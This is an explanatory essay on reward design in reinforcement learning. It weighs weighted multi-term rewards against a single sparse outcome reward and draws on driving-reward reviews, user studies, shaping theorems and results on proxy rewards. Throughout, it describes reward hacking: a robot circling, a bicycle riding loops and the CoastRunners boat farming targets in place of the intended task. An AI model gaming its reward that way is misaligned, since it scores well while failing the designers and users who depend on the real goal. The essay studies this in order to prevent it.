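# Can a single sparse reward replace a many-term reward function, and which reward should it be?

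## Many-term rewards, sparse rewards and the case for a single outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being told the right action. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number, and the system learns whatever behaviour that rule rewards.

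Designers usually care about several things, so they often give each its own reward term and add the terms with hand-chosen weights. Systems trained on such sums sometimes find unintended ways to score well. One proposed remedy is to discard the sum and reward only the final result. Many researchers never face this choice because they report results on established benchmarks that already include a reward, as Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that in a real application, the choice of reward is a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

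### One robot, two rewards

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to carry parcels from a van to a front door 60 metres away. Once a second it reads its sensors and sets its speed and direction. Its policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into a speed and direction, and training changes the policy. One trip is an episode, which ends when the robot delivers the parcel or after 300 seconds.

The quantity that training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

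G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours reaching the reward sooner. For the robot, a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.55 after 60 seconds and 0.05 after 300. The discount factor also sets a rough horizon, the stretch of time over which actions affect the return. Murphy notes that a factor of 1 − 1/T gives a horizon of about T steps, so 0.99 gives the robot a horizon of about 100 seconds. At γ = 0, only the reward from the next second would count.

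A designer who wants quick, smooth, careful deliveries might write this:

| Term | What it measures each second | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Metres per second | +1 |
| Distance | Metres left to the door | −0.02 |
| Smoothness | Change in speed since the last second | −0.5 |
| Tilt | Lean of the parcel, in degrees | −0.1 |
| Pavement | 1 if the robot is off the pavement | −1 |
| Delivery | 1 when the parcel arrives undamaged | +50 |

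Each term is there for a sensible reason. With a top speed of one metre per second, level ground and no discounting, a robot that drives straight to the door earns 60 for speed, loses 35.4 for distance and 0.5 for its one burst of acceleration, and collects 50 on delivery, for a return of 74.1. A robot that turns aside two metres short of the door and drives in small circles until time runs out earns about 254 and delivers nothing. One that circles for four minutes and delivers in the last two seconds earns about 305.

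Without discounting, a larger delivery bonus does not help, because the robot still gains 0.96 for every extra second of circling and delivery ends the trip. With γ = 0.99, delay reduces the value of the bonus, and prompt delivery earns more than circling once the bonus passes about 95. The table does not show this threshold, which changes with the speed weight, the distance weight and the discount.

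The circling robot is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the reward but fails to do what the designer wanted. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

The alternative reward for the robot is simply +1 when the parcel arrives undamaged and 0 at every other moment. It is a sparse reward because it is nonzero only on rare events. It is also an outcome reward, which means it depends on the result and not on how the robot reached it, so the robot gets no reward for circling.

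*VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes simulated tasks that each have a dense reward, which gives feedback at most steps, and a sparse counterpart. The dense reward for Soccer has weights of 3 for handling the object, 6.5 for bringing it into place and 10 for success. For Hunt Cow, the weights are 1 for attacking, 0.1 for navigation and 10 for success. The sparse versions keep only the success bonus. In Pass Water, success is defined as the dense reward exceeding −0.36, so the sparse version still depends on the dense formula and also requires someone to choose a threshold.

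### Three properties that vary separately

The two rewards for the robot differ in how many terms they have, how often the robot receives them, and whether they describe results or behaviour. Each of these can easily vary without the others, even for one robot on one street, but people tend to treat them as a single contrast between complicated and simple.

| Reward for the robot | Terms | When it pays | What it describes |
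|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when the parcel arrives undamaged | One | Once | Result |
| Metres gained towards the door | One | Every second | Partial result |
| +1 for the action an expert driver would take, −1 for any other | One | Every second | Behaviour |
| +1 if the robot never left the pavement, settled at the end | One | Once | Behaviour |
| +1 for arrival, −0.5 for damage, −0.2 for lateness, settled at the end | Three | Once | Results |
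| The six-term sum | Six | Every second | Both |

The reward for metres gained has a single term, given at every step. A similar reward, CaRL, already works in simulated driving and mainly rewards progress along the route. The expert-driver reward, adapted from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), gives +1 whenever the system takes the action that the desired policy would take and −1 otherwise. This single term completely prescribes the system's behaviour.

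Published rewards mix these properties. The robot-hand tasks in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) give a bonus for meeting the same condition that the evaluation uses, such as lifting a bottle to a height of 0.25 metres. Every task also has small penalties on joint velocity and abrupt changes of action. The task reward is therefore sparse and describes a result, but the whole reward has several terms and penalises behaviour throughout. Placing a plate in a dish rack needed one more term, a reward for moving the arm back towards its home position afterwards.

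A sparse reward can be non-zero at every step. Taxi, a small test problem that *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) classes as sparse, gives −1 for every action and +20 for completing the task. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparsity relative to a base, the reward that most transitions between states yield, which is usually zero. Reward density is the fraction of all transitions that yield more than the base, and a task has sparse rewards if that fraction is above zero but very small. In Taxi the base is −1, which gives the learner no information about where to go, and almost no transition yields more. The definition sets no cut-off, but it allows comparisons between tasks.

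How often an agent receives a reward is also separate from how much the reward helps it learn. An agent may learn more from a few well-placed rewards than from frequent, badly chosen ones. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treats sparseness and informativeness as distinct design targets and tries to build rewards that have both.

### What the reward hypothesis does and does not support

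All six rewards in the second table reach the learner as one number per step, however many terms go into it. The reward hypothesis, which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton in 2004, holds that one number is enough, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single received signal.

The reward hypothesis is about expressing reward as a single number, and doesn't support limiting it to a single term. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended the related view that reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their essay, notes that they expressly count "weighted combinations of objectives" among the things one number can represent. The robot's six-term sum is such a combination, so someone can accept the reward hypothesis in full and still prefer the sum.

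Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a fixed way of acting, the expert-driver construction makes the hypothesis trivially true. If a goal is a set of rational preferences over what might happen, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a plain sum of rewards is enough only when those preferences satisfy an extra condition called additivity. Otherwise, the learner needs a second signal that multiplies rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

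*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single number puts everything on one scale, so it cannot express a goal involving values that have no common measure or that the designer cannot rank against each other. A designer who refuses to say how many late parcels equal one injured pedestrian cannot express that refusal in a reward function. This problem affects the single-outcome reward as much as the weighted sum. The +1 reward treats a dented parcel, a parcel left in the van and a collision with a cyclist as equally bad, because it gives zero to all three.

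### The argument for a single sparse outcome

Stated as premises, the case for replacing the six terms with the one runs as follows.

1. There are fewer weights to get wrong. The six-term reward has six weights that interact, as the circling robot showed, and the +1 reward has none that matter, since doubling its one payment changes nothing about which policy is best. What would count against this is evidence that the choices have only moved elsewhere. The discount is one place to look. Suppose a fast route takes 60 seconds and breaks one parcel in twenty, while a gentle route takes 80 seconds and breaks none. With γ = 0.99 the fast route scores 0.52 against 0.45. With γ = 0.999 the gentle route wins, 0.92 against 0.89. The discount is acting as a weight on speed. If trained systems prove as sensitive to discounts, deadlines and success thresholds as they are to the weights of a sum, the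 premise loses most of its force.

2. It specifies what to achieve and leaves open how. A designer who pays for closeness to the door has guessed at a method, and the guess may be wrong: if a fence stands between van and door, the robot can get stuck at the nearest point of the fence. Trott (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, reports that simple distance-to-goal rewards often fail in this way, because learning settles into a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The evidence against the premise would be systems that reach the rewarded result by means the designer would have forbidden. The +1 reward is silent about flower beds, red lights and frightened dogs. Where the designer cares about the means, leaving them open is a defect.

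3. The total reward is finite, so loops do not pay. Finiteness alone is too weak for this. The circling robot's 254 is finite as well, and Murphy notes that any discounted return is finite if the individual rewards are bounded. The premise needs something stronger, namely that the system can collect the payment only once. That holds for the robot because delivery ends the episode. If the trip went on after delivery, and the robot could pick the parcel up and set it down again for another +1, the loop would return. Trained systems that found ways to repeat or reset the rewarded event would count against the premise. So would many-term rewards in which loops provably gain nothing, since the advantage would then not belong to the single outcome; a theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to make learning easier, identifies one such family.

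4. Its best policy is the one the designer would choose. This is the premise that matters most and the hardest to secure. Without discounting, every policy that always delivers intact within 300 seconds earns exactly 1, so a robot that dawdles for four minutes ties with a prompt one. With discounting the tie breaks, but in favour of whatever mixture of speed and breakage the discount implies. A single clear case in which the highest-scoring policy is one the designer would reject refutes the premise for that reward. Such cases are easiest to establish in small problems where the best policy can be calculated exactly. In larger ones a bad result may only show that training stopped short of the best policy.

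The arguments for a single sparse reward rest on three different properties. Having only one term removes the need to weight terms against each other. Rewarding a result leaves the agent free to choose its method, and giving the reward only once keeps the agent from collecting it repeatedly in a loop. A reward can have one of these properties without the others, but an experiment that replaces a dense sum of terms with a sparse success bonus changes all three at once.

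*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs and Natural Rewards* (2019) compares a sparse reward with a hand-designed shaped one for training a robot arm to insert a USB connector. The arm's final performance was substantially better with the sparse reward. The shaped reward gave faster progress at first but made full insertion harder, and the researchers suggest this may be because it set up competing goals. The result favours the single outcome on this task, but the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from dropping the extra terms or from giving reward less often.

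### Two costs

The first drawback is slow learning. A robot that starts by moving at random has to deliver a parcel by accident before it can learn anything from the +1 reward. If that happened once in 10,000 trips of five minutes each, the first reward would take about 35 days of continuous driving on average. The robot would then still have to work out which of several hundred earlier choices led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

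*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds the same dependence on lucky early successes in models that solve puzzles by generating video. Its training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones. On mazes, where the model already succeeded fairly often, a success-or-failure reward was enough. On two harder puzzles, FlowFree and Sokoban, the model almost never succeeded at the start. When every attempt in a group fails, they all score the same, and the model can't learn anything from comparing them. Giving partial credit for getting some of the structure right gave the model something to learn from.

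This matters more in some tasks than in others. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The robot example roughly fits this, since the task would be easy if the van were parked two metres from the door, even though the +1 reward would be just as sparse. In the USB experiments, all the methods reached very high success rates with sparse rewards, but learning from reward alone took about twice as long as methods that also had human demonstrations or an existing controller to build on.

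A single outcome is also hard to choose, because a program has to be able to check it. Suppose the outcome for a delivery robot is "the parcel arrives undamaged". A position sensor can confirm that the robot reached a door, but it may be the wrong door. A camera can confirm that the box looks intact, but not that the vase inside is unbroken. The customer can check the vase, but only after opening the box, perhaps a week later, when the episode is over and the robot has made hundreds of other trips. Each of these tests is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and a system that maximises it will exploit any difference between the two. David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed drawing rewards from measured consequences in the world, but somebody still has to decide which consequences to use and how long to wait for them.

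## What reviews and user studies show about hand-written reward functions

The parcel robot's six-term reward is made up, but published rewards for self-driving cars are much like it. One research team could evaluate nine of them in detail, and seven of those nine give a higher score to a crash than to leaving the car parked.

### Nineteen publications on driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that use reinforcement learning for driving. These included all 13 they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to study closely and wrote to the authors, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and termination conditions.

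The team applied eight checks to these rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping and 2 arguably do; none of the 8 shaped rewards in the close study comes with such an argument |
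| Preference order | Ranking two trips the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Encouraging bad behaviour that the system then learns | One reported case, not catastrophic |
| Missing outcomes | Leaving out a result that matters | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Measuring the same result in two terms | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the system behaves | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
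| Incomplete description | Omitting details that define the problem | 9 of 10 |

The first check follows the standard textbook advice to measure the results you want and leave the method to the learner. Many of the driving rewards score the method instead. One penalises every lane change, although a careful driver changes lanes to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Another, for a racing game, rewards staying near the middle of the track, and its designers admitted that this was partly why their cars missed the best racing lines. Identifying shaping terms takes some judgement because authors rarely say which terms are hints and which are goals.

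For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They excluded one of the ten reward functions because collisions are impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine scored the crash higher, mostly because the car had accumulated so much reward for speed or distance before crashing. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 for every metre of progress and, as the team interprets it, subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that wrecks the car. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores 501, compared with 0 for a car that stays parked.

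The two rewards that pass this check fail the next one, on risk. One of them comes from a 2018 paper by David Isele and colleagues on crossing road junctions. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds to drive, a time limit of 20 seconds and no discounting. The three possible trips then score as follows:

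- Arriving: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Staying put: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- Crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

The order is right. The acceptable risk comes from finding the chance of arrival, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying put:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835.

That is about five arrivals for every crash. Each arrival covers 20 metres and each crash 10, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than about 0.11 km per collision. The threshold for LeTS-Drive, the stricter of the two rewards, is about 1 km. By the team's rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 covers about 2,000 km between collisions. To raise the junction reward's threshold even to that level, its collision penalty would have to increase from 10 to roughly 180,000.

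The time limit matters as much as the weights. Isele's paper sets it at 60 seconds for junctions where the view is blocked. If nothing else changes, staying put then scores −3, and driving scores at least as well even with a crash every 0.05 km. With a limit above 202 seconds, crashing would score higher than waiting.

The seven rewards that rank the crash higher all contain shaping terms, and the other two contain none. Nine cases are few, but the split supports rewarding results over rewarding behaviour. It gives much less support to rewarding a single result. Suppose a car gets +1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. Crashing and staying parked both score 0, so the reward fails the second check, and any chance of arrival makes driving worth the risk. A car trained on this reward would still avoid crashes that stop it from arriving, but it would never decline a trip in a snowstorm. A reward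 with only two possible totals cannot fully rank three outcomes. A reward given at the end of the trip could rank all three by using three values, such as +1 for arriving, 0 for not setting out and a large negative number for a crash. That reward is still sparse and based on results, but someone has to choose the size of the crash penalty.

An untrained driving policy crashes so often that, with a realistic crash penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They leave it to later work to show that either approach succeeds with a reward that passes their checks.

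In another of their examples, rewarding only arrival works better than giving partial credit. One car service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward for the fraction of the route covered scores the two services equally, though the team would much rather use the second. A reward only for arrival gives the first service an average score of 0 and the second 0.5. The team did not simply adopt this reward because it also scores a drop-off one street short of the destination the same as a cancellation.

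These 19 publications are a selected sample. Researchers adjust a reward until their system behaves acceptably before they publish it, and Knox and colleagues think this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes. The published record may therefore leave out the worst first drafts. The scores also depend on assumed speeds and path lengths, and one of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

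A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), reaches similar conclusions. It sorts individual reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the publications it reviews add the terms up without weights to prioritise safety over speed. Others weight the terms by hand, with little to guide the choice. The most common safety term is a fixed collision penalty, which is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine publications leave out comfort, and none of the reviewed publications adjusts its reward to the driving context. The survey is not fully independent evidence, because at least seven of the publications it covers are also among the 19.

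Abouelazm and colleagues propose adding structure to the reward rather than reducing it to a single outcome. They recommend a collision penalty that depends on severity, a continuous measure of risk, and a ranked set of rules to replace the weights. They found no automatic way to test whether a reward is sound. The eight checks were the only procedure they found, and they consider some of them impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

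### Two rewards that paid for going in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent that falls over every few seconds will almost never reach a distant goal by accident, so they added a reward for moving towards it, with no matching penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer and lost nothing on the rest. Knox and colleagues cite the case among the catastrophic loopholes in the literature and describe the general pattern, in which an agent keeps collecting reward for progress and never arrives.

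Rewarding only arrival would have removed the reward for riding in circles. But the bicycle probably would not have learned to reach the goal, since the progress reward was meant to solve that problem. A penalty for moving away, equal to the reward for moving closer, would have cancelled the net reward for circling while still guiding the bicycle toward the goal.

The second case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on the game's score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The agent circled in one spot, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, attribute the failure to a correlation between points and winning that may hold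 in the situations a designer has in mind but not in others.

A single reward for crossing the finish line would also have prevented this loop, if the boat could collect it only once. It would still not penalize the boat for ramming other boats along the way.

Only the bicycle's failure came from a term that the designers had added. The boat's reward was a single number that the game already supplied, so the researchers had no weights to get wrong. The agent still failed, because it could collect that reward repeatedly without doing what the number was supposed to measure.

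### Thirty experts and a small grid

A review of driving rewards can't check them against a correct reward, because there is no agreed one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a task called Hungry Thirsty, where the correct reward is known. An agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

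The study's 30 participants came from four American research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, with a $10 bonus for the ten best-performing agents. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Everyone could choose the correct reward, which was 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This reward has one term and describes the desired result, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to eat will rarely receive it.

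Any of the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards by calculating the best policy under each one and comparing its performance with that of the best policy under the correct reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submissions passed this test, but only 47% passed when food and water were as far apart as possible. For the other 53%, the best policy did the task badly, even though the grid had at most 36 squares. Poor training can't explain these failures, because the researchers calculated the policies directly.

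One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. They rated being only hungry (0.3) above being only thirsty (−0.35). This ranking is sensible for individual moments, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that does this is always hungry but never thirsty, so it gets 0.3 on every step. An agent that eats until it gets thirsty gains about 10, loses about 9 on the walk to the water and gains 2.7 on the way back, even if it never gets thirsty on the return walk. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

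In the researchers' analysis of what participants said aloud, 83% chose reward values by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant who mentioned this accumulation warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay by the water to collect it. But the same participant submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state, and it fails when the food and water are far apart.

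Booth and colleagues also tested whether people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layout, they retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the final choice on at least one algorithm. In one case the discarded reward scored 138,092 and the chosen one 1,031. The test makes overfitting easy to find, since the final choice only has to lose on one of the three algorithms, and the test does not take into account the participant's own algorithm and settings.

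Larger computer experiments support the same conclusion without that weakness. The team ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed the true task after training on them, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings at different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller comparison of 107 rewards across four algorithms, only one pair of algorithms had a correlation above 0.2. A designer who adjusts a reward until it works may therefore have found one that works only with a particular discount factor, learning rate and algorithm.

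The correct one-term reward did well in some of these experiments, and for two of the four algorithms it was the best of the 107 reward functions. At a discount of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 gave −0.05 for any hungry step and 0.5 for any other, which is the correct reward with different numbers. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox notes that rescaling a reward never changes which policies are best, and that adding a constant to every step doesn't either when all episodes have the same length, as they do here. At a discount of 0.5, which gives a horizon of about two steps, the best reward function also gave extra reward for not being thirsty. An agent that looks only two steps ahead has little reason to walk to the water unless it is rewarded for drinking.

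None of this evidence compares people who write sparse rewards with people who write dense ones. The researchers supplied the outcome measure, and almost every participant then built a different reward on top of it. It is unknown how well the same experts would have chosen an outcome themselves, and few studies have asked people to try. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that Hungry Thirsty is a single small task. Adjusting rewards by trial and error is widespread, though. In their separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

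### Treating a written reward as evidence

If experts often write down the wrong reward, a system could treat the reward as evidence of what they want instead of taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. They assume that a designer tries out rewards in some training situations and settles on one that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is then good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but not in others.

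In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she never thinks about lava. The robot later meets some. To work out what she would have wanted, it considers many candidate versions of her true reward and asks how likely she would have been to write what she wrote under each:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

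The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate. A candidate with a heavy penalty for lava and one with no penalty lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and chooses a route that scores well even under the plausible candidate that gives it the lowest score.

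In simulation, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which caused the literal robots' decline. The cautious robots did worse because they had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the sorted squares, and the sorted types are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The simulated designer was a formula, and all the rewards were weighted sums of features.

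A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), had people tune reward weights both for all the training environments at once and for each environment separately. It combined the separate answers using the same kind of inference as the earlier work. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, tuning separately took 51% less time on average. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was 70% smaller. Much of the difficulty of a weighted sum seems to be finding one set of weights that suits every situation. Both methods involve tuning weights, so the study does not compare either with a sparse reward.

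Inverse reward design would have the parcel robot treat its reward, +1 for an undamaged delivery, as evidence of what the designer wants. Read literally, that reward implies that flower beds don't matter, but how strong the evidence is depends on where the designer tested the robot. If the test street had flower beds and the designer was happy to see the robot drive over them, the missing penalty suggests that they really don't matter. If the street had none, the missing penalty is no evidence either way, and a cautious robot should go around them. Although the designer wrote only one term, the robot has to consider rewards with many other possible terms, and the method works only if one of those rewards is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid an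 unexpected pot of gold.

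## What proofs show about adding terms to a reward and leaving them out

Knox and colleagues closely studied eight shaped driving rewards, none of which came with an argument that its shaping was harmless. A 1999 theorem proves that one family of added terms is harmless. Later theorems about leaving terms out are less reassuring, and they matter more for the proposal to replace a many-term reward with a reward for a single outcome.

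The proofs all assume a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks an action at each step and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Which added terms are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a designer can add a bonus to a reward without changing which policies are best. Their answer uses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. For the parcel robot, Φ could be minus the number of metres left to the door. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

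F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds if the episode never ends and γ is below 1, because γᵀ approaches zero. The system can't control where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect how the policies rank.

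*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives a small example without discounting. A cyclist moves along a row of states towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every step that doesn't reach it gives −1. The designer wants to encourage steps towards the goal.

| Bonus | Step forward | Step back | One loop |
|---|---|---|---|
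| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential that rises by 3 per state | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, the cyclist always gets more reward by riding another loop before finishing, which is why Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles. A loop adds no net reward under the potential, so it lowers the total by exactly as much as it did before the potential was added. A potential for having the ball would also stop the football-playing agent from repeatedly touching the ball instead of trying to win, because losing the ball would subtract as much reward as gaining it had added.

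The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook, but without it an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth between two states. Suppose γ is 0.99 and two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 3. If the added reward is the plain difference in potential, the agent receives 3 for the step forward and a penalty of 3 for the step back, which discounting reduces to 2.97, so each loop gains 0.03. The correct formula gives 2.97 for the step forward, and the discounted penalty for the step back cancels it exactly.

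Progress bonuses can also favour the wrong behaviour if the designer mishandles the end of a trip. Suppose the parcel robot gets +1 for delivery plus a bonus for every metre gained, there is no discounting, and the designer stops counting when time runs out. A robot that always parks two metres short of the door scores 58 without delivering anything, while one that delivers half the time and otherwise never leaves the van averages 30.5. The reward that scored two car services by the fraction of the route they covered had the same fault. Setting the potential to zero at every ending, including a time-out, fixes this. Each trip then collects 60 in bonuses however it ends, so the robot that sometimes delivers averages 60.5 and the one that parks scores 60.

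Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus of a different form changes the best policy in some environment, although it may be harmless in the one being used. For example, a constant penalty per step is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it favours short episodes when the system can end them early.

By this theorem, the speed term in the robot's six-term reward is unsafe because the robot receives it for moving in any direction. The distance term is also unsafe because it penalizes every second the robot spends away from the door. The designer could make it safe by basing it on changes in distance and setting the potential to zero at every ending. The terms for smoothness, tilt and leaving the pavement aren't potentials either, but the designer has a reason to want them to change the best policy, since a rough ride or a trampled verge is bad in itself. A potential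 can't express preferences about how the trip should go, though it can help the robot find the door.

The number of terms is therefore not a problem in itself. The sum of several potentials is also a potential, so a success bonus with ten potential-based hints has exactly the same best policies as the success bonus alone. It is also equally safe from loops, so this advantage is not unique to sparse rewards.

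The guarantee covers how policies rank, not how fast the agent learns. Learning speed depends on how well the potential Φ estimates the best return obtainable from each state. Klassen points out that if Φ equalled that return, the agent would have almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues tested such estimates on a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, estimating the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. On another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the estimate on the number of flags already collected. They report substantial reductions in learning time.

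Few robotics projects have followed this advice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that robotics has relied mostly on ordinary shaping, while most studies of potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems. Designers often find it hard to express what they know about a task as a potential.

### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Removing a term is riskier than adding a potential, because that term may be the only one that measures something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a simple model. A person wants more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources prevent anyone from raising them all indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

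The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the robot had not finished optimizing it.

This may not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to meet the first condition. The result applies to any method of optimisation because it depends only on how far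 the robot optimises.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. An even balance would give 5 for each, a total of 20. If no quantity can fall below zero, fully optimising the two rewarded quantities gives 7.07 for each and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total rises at first and then falls, whichever two quantities the designers reward, so early results would give them false confidence.

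The following made-up example, which is not from the paper, compares missing terms with bad weights. A restaurant has 12 units of staff time to divide among cooking, service and cleaning. The true utility is √a + √b + √c, where a, b and c are the units each task gets, so each extra unit spent on a task helps less than the one before. A system divides the time to maximise its reward, a weighted sum of some of these square roots.

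| What the reward includes | Resulting split | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| All three, with equal weights | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
| All three, with weights of 2:1:1 | 8, 2, 2 | 5.66 |
| Cooking and service, with equal weights | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |
| Cooking only | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 |

Doubling one weight by mistake does far less harm than leaving out an attribute. The weight on cooking would have to be four times too large before the three-term reward did as badly as the two-term one, and no set of positive weights does worse than rewarding cooking alone.

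This tolerance of bad weights comes from the square roots. If the reward were a weighted sum of plain amounts, 2a + b + c, the system would give all 12 units to cooking and the utility would be 3.46, the same as if the designer had left out the other two terms. Many hand-written rewards are sums like this. Including every term helps only if each one captures how quickly its benefits diminish.

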